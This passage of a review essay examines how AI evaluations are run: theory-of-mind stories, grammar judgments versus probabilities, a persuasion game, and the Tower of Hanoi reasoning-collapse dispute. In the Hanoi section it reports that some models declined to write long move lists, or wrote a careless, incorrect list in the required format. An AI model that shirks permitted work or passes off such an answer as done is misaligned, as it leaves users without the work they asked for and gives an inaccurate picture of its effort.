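Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. This counts against Kosinski's suggestion about the cause, although Pi and colleagues do not rule it out. Stating that the character recognized the contents produced the large gain. The same addition brought GPT-3.5 to only 54%, slightly better than guessing.

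GPT-4 scored 90% on the amended stories, which were no closer to the standard test than Ullman's were. This is evidence that it was doing more than matching a familiar pattern. But the added sentence supplied an inference that readers are supposed to make themselves. As Pi and colleagues point out, working out that people recognize what they see in front of them is arguably part of theory of mind. Their test also limited answers to 30 tokens, which left the models almost no room to reason.

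### People given the same alterations

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this with 757 participants. They used three stories about a moved object, and each participant read only one version of one story. In the standard version, Lucy leaves a carton of orange juice in a cupboard, and Mia moves it to the fridge while she is out. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives the results for four alterations:

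| Alteration | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | Failed | Failed |
| Object on the containers, not in them | Failed | Failed |
| Lucy hears in advance that Mia will move the juice | Did better | Failed |
| The question is about Mia, who moved it | Did better | Not among its reported failures |

Many people said that Lucy would look where she had left the juice, even when she could have seen it somewhere else. In both versions that people failed, her belief can change only after she comes back into the room. Perhaps they thought she would go to the old place from habit, or they were reading quickly and recognized a familiar kind of story. Failing these two versions can't by itself show that a model lacks theory of mind, because people fail them too.

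The story in which Mia tells Lucy her plan is better evidence against GPT-4. Lucy's belief changes before she returns, and people followed this change but GPT-4 did not. The popcorn story, which involves a mislabeled container, also remains an open question, because Strachan and colleagues altered only stories about moved objects. Pi and colleagues cite the result as if it covered mislabeled containers too.

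The original experiment also included new stories, and GPT-4 answered almost all of them correctly, but they kept the standard plot and changed only the names, places and objects. A reviewer objected to this in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024) and offered a different plot. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who thinks about taking out the concert tickets but doesn't touch them. After Anna comes back, Beth moves the tickets to another pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the original pocket, although she was there when Beth moved them. One example can't show how often GPT-4 makes this mistake, but it illustrates how limited a test it was to change only the names, places and objects.

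### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

Strachan and colleagues also gave models and people tests of irony, hints, misleading or non-literal remarks, and faux pas. A faux pas is a remark that the speaker doesn't realize will hurt someone. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. In every faux pas story, the expected answer to this kind of question is no.

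GPT-4 matched or beat people on the other tests but scored well below them on this one. It correctly answered that Jill would feel hurt, but usually replied that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. GPT-3.5 gave that kind of reply more often. Only two of the 349 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stated that the speaker knew. Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on most of the tests, did better than people on this one, with a perfect score in all but one run.

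GPT-4's failure had three possible explanations. It might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might have treated both possibilities as equally likely, or it might have rated the right answer more likely without giving it as a definite answer. Strachan and colleagues therefore asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered every item correctly.

That result could have come from a bias towards saying that people don't know things, since "didn't know" was always the right answer. To check, the researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did know, or gave no clue. GPT-4's answers followed the clues, as people's did. When there was no clue, it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 6 of 90 when the remark suggested ignorance. LLaMA2-70B gave similar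 answers whether the remark implied knowledge or gave no clue, so its perfect score on the original test had probably come from the bias.

GPT-4's failure and LLaMA2-70B's success on the original test were thus both misleading. Strachan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's caution to training meant to stop it from inventing facts. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without that training. The caution also somewhat resembled human behavior. A reviewer of the paper shared GPT-4's doubts about another story, in which a man says he dislikes apple pie, and only 78% of people gave the expected answer.

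### Changing the question and changing the story

Asking GPT-4 what was more likely did not alter the story about the curtains, and the right answer was still that Lisa didn't know. Making the popcorn bag transparent left the sentence about Sam's belief the same but changed the facts, and with them the right answer. A new question about the same story changes how a tester draws out an answer. A new story widens the range of problems on which the model has to succeed. (Renaming the actions in a planning problem changes only the wording.)

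A defender of GPT-4 can fairly reply that the question in the faux pas test invited caution, and that a better question brings out the right answer. There is no similar reply to the failure on the transparent-bag story. A defender could retest the model on that altered story with a better prompt or more room to reason, and success would show that the conditions had mattered. But pointing to the model's success on the original story isn't enough, because a claim that a model understands what others believe covers both stories. Failure on either one is evidence that the ability is narrower than claimed.

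Kosinski's own method relies on this principle. The true-belief controls are altered stories, and he required models to pass them because success on the false-belief versions alone could have come from a shortcut. Davinci-003's score fell from 60% to 20% when it was tested on a wider range of stories, with the same sentences to complete and the same scoring of each answer.

An altered story can be a bad test if it is ambiguous, if people also fail it, or if it makes demands that have little to do with beliefs. Researchers can check for these problems by testing the story on people and finding out which inference the model fails to make, as Strachan and Pi and their colleagues did. But the possibility of such problems doesn't make every altered story an unfair version of the original question.

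The two sides' claims are compatible once each specifies the test conditions and the range of tasks it covers. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks by completing sentences, with no chance to reason first. Under similar conditions, it was right about a fifth of the time when the mislabeled container was transparent. Neither Kosinski nor Ullman has a reason to reject either figure, but they can still disagree about whether an ability with such a gap should be called "theory of mind".

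### What the tests are meant to measure

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) return to this question in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They say that researchers use "theory of mind" in two senses: giving the answers that people give about others' minds, or reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. They argue that most positive claims rest on matching answers, while most negative claims use altered stories to show that the computation is different, so both kinds of claim could be true.

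They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes itself by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we needn't conclude that it recognizes itself or that the test is useless for animals. The example also answers Kosinski's argument that if models pass these tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. A test can be informative about children, who have seen far less text than a model, but much less informative about a system that may have found another way to pass.

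Kosinski thinks the difference matters less in practice. He follows the computer scientist Alan Turing, who observed that we credit other people with thought because of how they behave. A machine that reliably predicts what people believe could advise or manipulate them, however it makes its predictions.

The two senses do not explain the whole dispute. GPT-4 failed to match people's answers on the story in which Mia tells Lucy her plan, which counts against it in either sense. On the transparent containers, GPT-4 and people made the same mistake, but this match in behavior does not show whether they made it for the same reason.

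Hu and colleagues also warn that developers may train later models on published test items, which would improve the models' scores on those items without changing how they reason. Ullman expected this in 2023 and declined to publish a systematic set of alterations. Passing his eight stories is therefore weak evidence that a new model understands what others believe, unless it also passes unpublished ones.

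### Using beliefs to persuade someone

In all these tests, the model comments on a story it plays no part in. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game in which a player must find out what someone believes and then change that person's mind.

A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target is a program that always picks the best proposal for its own goals, based on the information it has. The persuader has four facts that the target lacks. The persuader may not lie, and wins by disclosing the right two facts. For example, suppose the persuader wants proposal A, but the target would currently choose C, and one of its goals is to avoid fast development. Saying that A slows development and C speeds it up will make the target choose A. But if the persuader also reveals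 all the advantages of B, the target will choose B.

The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition. Moore and colleagues ran about 200 games per condition with 124 people, and the same number of games with the reasoning model o1-preview.

| Condition | People | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Target's knowledge and goals revealed | 22% | 78% |
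| Target's knowledge and goals hidden | 29% | 11 points below people |

o1-preview's exact score in the hidden condition is unclear. The reported gap to people implies 18%, while a reported gain of 68 points when the information was revealed implies 10%. Either way, Moore and colleagues found that it was not significantly above the 10% that they had set as a generous estimate for chance. Once it had the target's beliefs and goals, though, it was far better than people at choosing what to disclose.

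Part of the difference came from asking questions. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. Telling o1-preview to ask first might have raised its score, but the game is partly a test of whether players know they need to ask. The revealed condition gives the model the answers to these questions, which makes the problem easier in the same way as telling GPT-4 that Sam recognized the popcorn.

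People were not good at this game either. Some never persuaded the target, though others won every time. The target was also unusually simple. It took every message at face value and shared its knowledge and goals only when explicitly asked. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that, in late 2024, a leading reasoning model could use beliefs well when it was given them, but often failed to find them out itself. This is narrower than the significant gap in social reasoning that the paper describes.

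Standard false-belief stories stopped being a useful test in 2023, when GPT-4 and even weaker models answered them almost perfectly. The low scores on altered stories come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had little or no room to reason, and the MindGames scores come from models that are now about two years old. Much stronger models have replaced all of them, so these scores don't show the limits of language models in 2026. But o1-preview's poor score suggests that room to reason is not enough if a model doesn't use it to work out what the other person knows.

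## Were models and people tested under the same conditions?

Strachan and colleagues tested people as well as GPT-4 and found that people also failed some of the altered belief stories. But comparing models with people can mislead if the two groups take different versions of a test, and two disputes over grammar centered on this problem. In one, researchers disagreed about whether to ask models if a sentence is correct or to measure the probability they assign to it. In the other, only the people had practiced the task.

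### Asking whether a sentence is correct

Consider these two sentences:

- The key to the drawers is on the table.
- The key to the drawers are on the table.

The second is ungrammatical because the verb must agree with "key", even though the plural "drawers" is closer. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) showed models one sentence at a time and asked, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covered eight kinds of construction, including this kind of agreement. Three OpenAI models (ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, called davinci2 and davinci3) answered each question ten times.

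| Model | Right answers | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because half the sentences were grammatical. Davinci3 accepted nearly all the correct sentences, but also most of the incorrect ones. On average, about two of a model's ten answers to a question differed from its usual answer. Counting only the usual answers strengthened the bias toward "yes", raising its share from 75% to 85%.

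Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, also ten times each, by pressing one key for "correct" and another for "not correct". They did much better than the models on ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to grammatical violations.

### Measuring the probability of a sentence

People can speak grammatically without knowing what "grammatical" means. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues objected that asking models whether a sentence is grammatical tests their knowledge of the term as well as their grammar. They relied on Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), which found that models generally did worse when asked questions about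 language than when judged by the probabilities behind their predictions.

The alternative method asks the model nothing. A tester feeds in each sentence and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to its words, each in view of the words before it:

P(*s*) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

The sentences "The key to the drawers is on the table" and "The key to the drawers are on the table" form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under test. Suppose that after "The key to the drawers" a model gives "is" a probability of 12% and "are" 3%, and that it gives "on the table" the same probability in both sentences. The first sentence is then four times as probable as the second, so the model passes on this pair.

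Hu and colleagues built a matching partner for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences in each pair. Davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% on every construction except center embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. People scored only 47.1% on that construction. The lower a sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability under the model) relative to its partner's, the more people had accepted it in the first study, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

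The first study also had people press one of two keys but let models reply freely. Hu and colleagues therefore gave models the instruction that people had seen, to respond with C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

This retest partly supports both sides. The two older models were poor at judging sentences, even when given the instruction that people had followed. The newer models were good at it, although the sentences had been public for some time and might have been in their training data. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) also found that GPT-4's answers were steadier than those of GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard.

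### Is there a cut-off between good and bad sentences?

The original researchers replied in Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), *Reply to Hu et al.*, that people judge one sentence at a time, while the new method lets a model compare two. If probability reveals what a model knows about grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best possible cut-off in the new data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as the models scored when asked directly.

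They also objected to how the testers scored the retest. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the testers counted this as the answer C. The objection to scoring that reply this way is fair, but the letter gives no count of such cases, so it doesn't show that the scoring changed the result.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argued that a cut-off should not exist even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. A sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its form, and some messages are much rarer than others. Let P(*m*) be the probability of a message, ε the chance of making an error in expressing it, and *K* the number of forms the error could take. On their assumptions, the correct sentence *s* has a probability of about (1 − ε)P(*m*). A version *s*′ with one error has about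 ε(1 − ε)P(*m*)/*K*. Dividing one by the other gives

P(*s*) / P(*s*′) ≈ *K* / ε

How common a message is affects comparisons between unrelated sentences, but it cancels out within a pair because both sentences express the same message. With one error per 100 sentences and ten possible forms, a correct sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as its faulty partner. If another message is 10,000 times rarer, its correct sentence is still ten times less probable than the faulty version of the common one. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. On 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, the researchers confirmed their predictions that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap and that models would agree with people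 within pairs.

This is a convincing answer to the argument from the missing cut-off. It leaves the difference in the task, since people can judge "The moons emerge" without seeing a partner. A correction to the raw probabilities narrows that difference. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a score for single sentences that allows for length and for how common the words are:

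SLOR = (log P(*s*) − log P₁(*s*)) / length

P₁(*s*) is the probability of the sentence's words taken one by one, ignoring their order. With this score, an early neural network's ratings correlated with people's at 0.53, and later models reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a different correction. So a model's probabilities carry information about single sentences once a tester has corrected for some factors unrelated to grammar.

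### The man near the cabinet

In the second dispute, the negative result came from probabilities. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with one subject and verb nested inside another:

- Short: The keys that the man holds are …
- Long: The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are …

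In both "the keys that the man holds are" and the longer "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". The researchers checked whether each model gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. On the short sentences, the largest GPT-2 was almost perfect. Adding "near the cabinet" made all four models much worse at the inner verb, "holds". When the first and third nouns were plural and the second singular, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets", the models chose the wrong form more than half the time. The abstract's "below chance" is true of this combination of nouns, not of the long sentences as a whole.

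In an earlier experiment, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but stayed above chance. That experiment was in Italian, so the language differed as well as the procedure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the people also received instructions, training and feedback on the task. GPT-2 received only the beginning of each sentence.

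Andrew Lampinen tried to make the conditions more alike. According to Lappin, Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. He put two or eight example sentences in the prompt before each test sentence. Two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received.

| Model | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
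| Chinchilla, 7 billion weights | At least as good as people; better on the more complex sentences | Significantly better than with two |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | Better than people on almost all structures | Significantly better than with two |

The models also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on. However, Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the difference between the two studies' results could come from the better model, the better prompt, or both. The improvement from two examples to eight is clearer evidence that the prompt mattered, because the model's weights stayed the same.

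### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished what people know about their language from what they do on a given occasion. In 1965, Noam Chomsky called the first competence and the second performance. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows English. People can also perform well without competence, as when a student who knows none of the material passes an exam by cheating.

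The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarizes his argument that a difference in scores may come from how each group was given the task, and so reveal little about a difference in ability. A fair comparison should therefore place similar burdens on models and people, which may require different procedures for each.

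Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers mostly use the distinction to question language models' successes, and seldom their failures. One mistake, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to take a failure as proof that the ability is missing when something else caused it. A second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a method that works on new problems just because people use a different one. Millière and Rathkopf don't claim that a model always has the ability it fails to show, and they recommend looking inside the model to find the cause of a failure.

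In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested how models of different sizes are affected by auxiliary task demands, meaning whatever a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Small children often fail a test because of such demands, for example by misunderstanding the question, and older children cope better. If models are similar, a more demanding version of a test should lower small models' scores most. The researchers compared two versions of each of four tests on 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

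| Test | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Gap reliably smaller in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Yes |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | No |
| Last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly | Yes |
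| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes, narrowly |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though the tempting answer is $3.

In the grammar test, both versions used the same sentence pairs, so the lower scores on the demanding version came from having to answer a question. Two families of models, Pythia and OLMo, did little better than guessing when asked, but did better when scored by probability. The result is limited because the researchers used only one wording for each question, and none of the models had received the later training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions. The effect on a current commercial model is likely to be much smaller.

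It is not always clear which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a puzzle in which models must continue a pattern of letters after the tester has shuffled the alphabet. Models did worse with the shuffled alphabet, and their defenders blamed the counting it required. But people have to count too, and it seems to hinder them less. The defenders consider the test unfair, but someone who thinks counting is part of reasoning about patterns will conclude that the models have a real weakness.

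### The case against making allowances

Critics have good reasons to distrust adjustments that add example sentences to a model's prompt. Native speakers already know how to make a verb agree with its subject, so the instructions they receive mainly explain what to do in the experiment. Example sentences can also show the model the construction being tested. If two examples were enough to explain the task, the further gain from eight suggests that the examples were also helping with the construction.

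Researchers also can't read the probability of a sentence directly from a person's mind, as they can from a model. People therefore get credit only for what they report, while models get credit for a preference they may be unable to report. If both groups must do the same task, davinci2 and davinci3 can be scored only on their judgments, which were poor.

The two defenses also favored opposite methods. Defenders in the first dispute preferred raw probabilities to a prompt, while Lampinen, in the second, added a prompt after raw probabilities had given the bad result. A tester who may always switch to a method that the model passes can never find a failure. Dentella and colleagues raised this danger in their original paper, writing that if critics may reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like abilities becomes unfalsifiable.

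People in the nested-sentence experiment also received practice and feedback, which could have taught them the construction too. Lampinen's result therefore supports the claim that a large model with a few examples does as well as people with training. It does not show that GPT-2 without examples, or people without training, could handle such sentences. Chinchilla's success on deeper nesting makes it less likely that it only copied its examples.

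Psychologists often credit children with knowledge that they can't put into words. Hu and Frank mention infants of six to nine months who look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can name it themselves. By the same reasoning, if a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, that is evidence that it has learned something about grammar. But it is not evidence that the model can judge grammar as people do, which is what the first study tested.

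An allowance is easier to accept when the tester identifies a specific obstacle, removes it without giving away the answer, and decides in advance what would count as failure. Measuring probabilities on the same sentence pairs meets the first two requirements. It is less clear that adding examples of the construction avoids giving away the answer.

### Giving both groups the same test

Later studies compared people and models more directly, and one showed how much the conditions can change people's scores. Dentella and other colleagues had reported in 2024 that people understood short statements better than models did. One item, written partly in the passive voice, describes Cleo kissing Alice and Mary kissing both of them. The question is whether Mary was kissed, and the expected answer is no.

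Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave these items to 120 people in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*. Half saw the statements and the question together, and the other half could not go back to the statements once the question appeared. The models' scores in the table come from an earlier version of the study, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

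| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People, 2024 study | 90% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues think that people who can't reread are the better comparison, because we usually hear language only once. This choice is doubtful for a comparison with language models, because a transformer can draw on every earlier token when it answers, much as people can when they are allowed to reread. People who could reread did slightly better than GPT-4 but worse than o1-mini, and worse than GPT-5, which the researchers tested in December 2025.

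The first study's scoring of longer answers had also put models at a disadvantage. Rakshit and colleagues showed new participants 840 of the models' original responses. For 22.7% of the responses, the first study had marked the answer wrong, but at least four-fifths of the new participants who judged it called it right. The opposite happened for 6.4%.

The 120 people who had answered the questions about the short statements also rated seven sentences that linguists had classified as grammatical or ungrammatical, and they disagreed with the linguists on six. They gave "The key to the drawers are on the table" an average of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant fully grammatical. GPT-4o's ratings of similar sentences moved closer to the linguists' when the prompt asked it to answer as an expert in formal syntax. A tester therefore has to decide whether the right answer is the rule or the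 usual human opinion. (Seven sentences are too few to say how often the two conflict.)

Using the same procedure for people and models can still put one group at a disadvantage. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) describes a test in which people and models answered the same 42 questions per language, three times each, in random order and in one word. Replies such as "unclear" counted as wrong for both groups, but this rule penalizes a model more if training has made it reluctant to guess.

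Testing people and models under the same conditions doesn't always favor the models. Lappin reports an experiment in which people and five models followed the same instructions to write stories about film images. On a combined measure of coherence, people scored 0.50 and the best models scored 0.45. A longer prompt narrowed the gap, with people at 0.48 and the best models at 0.46.

Newer models have largely removed the original reason for not asking models directly about grammar. In another experiment that Lappin describes, Jang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of sentences from people and from models that can also process images. When the sentences appeared without a picture, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's. For two smaller models, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.84 when the models were asked for ratings, but only 0.72 and 0.79 when the researchers used the probabilities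 the models assigned to the sentences. LLaVA-1.5, an older model not trained to follow prompts, reached only 0.39 when asked, although its probabilities agreed with people's ratings about as well as the others' did.

A model may judge sentences accurately using different knowledge from the kind it uses to write. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models that did well by both methods. If a model consulted its own probabilities when judging a sentence, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match a nearly identical model's. The researchers found no sign of this closer match. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that the conclusion rests on failing to find an effect, and that knowledge used only for judging sentences would still be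 knowledge of language. If the two kinds of knowledge are separate, a high score by one method does not show that a model would score well by the other.

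## Did reasoning models fail hard puzzles because they ran out of room to answer?

The output limit hardly matters in a grammar test, where each judgment takes one word, but it can matter a great deal in a long puzzle. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported that leading reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics replied that the biggest puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write, and that some had no solution. The critics were right on both points, but the models had already begun to fail on solvable puzzles with short answers.

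### Four puzzles that a tester can enlarge

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first and the largest disk at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and must get the whole stack to the third peg. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

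*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, since each extra disk roughly doubles the work. The other three puzzles grow more slowly.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
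| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river | 11 moves for three pairs; roughly proportional to *n* |
| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one in a given order | Roughly proportional to *n* |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with up to three actor-agent pairs, and three people in larger ones.

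Apple's researchers tested three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on. For comparison, they used the standard model DeepSeek-V3 and Claude with thinking off. They collected 25 responses for each size of puzzle, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The prompt asked for the complete list of moves, and a program simulated them. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The models had no tools.

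The standard models did better than the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy, which the researchers called "accuracy collapse". In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The researchers also looked at the chains of thought and found that on small puzzles, models often reached the right answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones. One model solved a tower of two disks in three moves and then went over the same solution six more times. On medium puzzles, models tended to find the right answer late, after several wrong ones, and on the largest puzzles they never found it. The chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the point of collapse, even though the models had tokens left.

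The models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt contained the standard algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers found this surprising because following an algorithm should take much less computation than discovering one. They suggested that current models might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning, but acknowledged that their four puzzles represent only a small part of the range of reasoning tasks.

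### A reply that its author meant as a joke

A few days later, a short comment appeared whose first author was an AI model. Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that Apple's results came mostly from the way the researchers had designed the tests. "C. Opus" was Claude Opus 4, another Anthropic model, which wrote much of the text. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. They made four main points:

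- A complete list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit within the output limit.
- Models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short because it was getting too long, and the grading program counted this as a failure to solve the puzzle.
- River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three.
- When asked for a program that prints the moves, models handled 15 disks.

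The technology news site VentureBeat presented the comment as a serious rebuttal and wrote that changing the format had removed the collapse entirely. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen then explained that the comment was a joke and full of mistakes. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that he meant it as "obvious satire" and realized he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality.

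The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, saw the confession as a vindication of Apple's paper. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and said Apple's conclusions still looked basically correct. But whether six pairs can cross the river doesn't depend on Lawsen's intentions, so each of the comment's points needs to be checked separately. Kellogg thought the joke had found real problems, and Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, made two of the same criticisms seriously in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025).

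### How many disks fit into 64,000 tokens?

The comment's worst mistake was in its main calculation, which in the first version assumed that a model had to write the full sequence again at every move. At 5 tokens per move, *n* disks would need about 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens. Opus and Lawsen concluded that the token limit would stop the models at seven or eight disks, where Apple had found the collapse.

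The final answer has to list the moves only once, so the formula should not square the number of moves. The stated limits also did not follow from the formula, which gives about 80,600 tokens for seven disks and about 325,000 for eight. The figure for eight disks is five times what DeepSeek-R1 could write, yet R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of its responses. The corrected comment counts each move once, at about 10 tokens, which puts the limit at 12 disks for Claude and R1 and at 13 for o3-mini, which could write 100,000 tokens. It also acknowledges that the collapse came at fewer disks than these limits.

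Apple's prompt also required models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their chain of thought. The last column of this table therefore allows for one draft of the list as well as the answer.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Tokens for a draft and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,540 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
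| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can write the answer for 12 disks but not for 13. If it follows the instruction to write a draft, it has room for only 11. The June version of Apple's paper included towers of 15 and 20 disks, whose correct answers could not fit within the limit. Scoring those responses as failures of reasoning was an error, and the researchers removed all towers of more than 12 disks in the revised version.

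The same table shows that the hard limit can't explain a collapse at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need only 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance, so Claude or R1 would have to use about 250 tokens per move to run out of room there. A model might also write down the position of every disk after each move. If that took another 60 tokens per move, eight disks would need about 18,000 tokens, which fits, and ten would need about 72,000, which doesn't. A model that did this could therefore run out of room somewhat before 12 disks, but not at eight.

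Apple's researchers had better evidence than these estimates. If a response had only run out of room, its moves would be correct up to the point where the list stops. But the models usually made an illegal move long before the end, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. The hard limit therefore doesn't explain the failures at these sizes, and Apple is right on this point.

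The evidence better supports a weaker version of the objection, that a model may stop trying because it predicts that the list will be very long. Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and found that from nine disks upward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It then gave the correct algorithm and wrote an incorrect list in the required format without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4, in the ordinary chat application, often refused to attempt ten disks.

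This explains the shrinking chains of thought more simply than a fundamental limit on reasoning does. The models had tokens left, as Apple's researchers said, but at least one model avoided using them. Chan considers that good judgment, but the user had asked for the moves, so a model that writes a careless list instead has not done the task. The scoring rule was a defensible measure of whether the models complied, but it couldn't show whether a model that failed was able to list the moves correctly. A prompt telling the model to continue whatever the length would have helped to show that.

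Chan saw this behavior only with nine or more disks, so it does not explain the failures at seven and eight. He did not rerun Checker Jumping or Blocks World. A River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves is short enough that no model needs to refuse to write out the solution.

### One mistake per hundred moves

Occasional errors could explain a collapse even when a model has plenty of room to answer. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of making *k* moves without a mistake is *p*ᵏ. Solving eight disks takes 255 moves, so a model with *p* = 0.99 would succeed about 8% of the time. There would also be a 13% chance that all 25 of its responses failed, giving a measured accuracy of zero.

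| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
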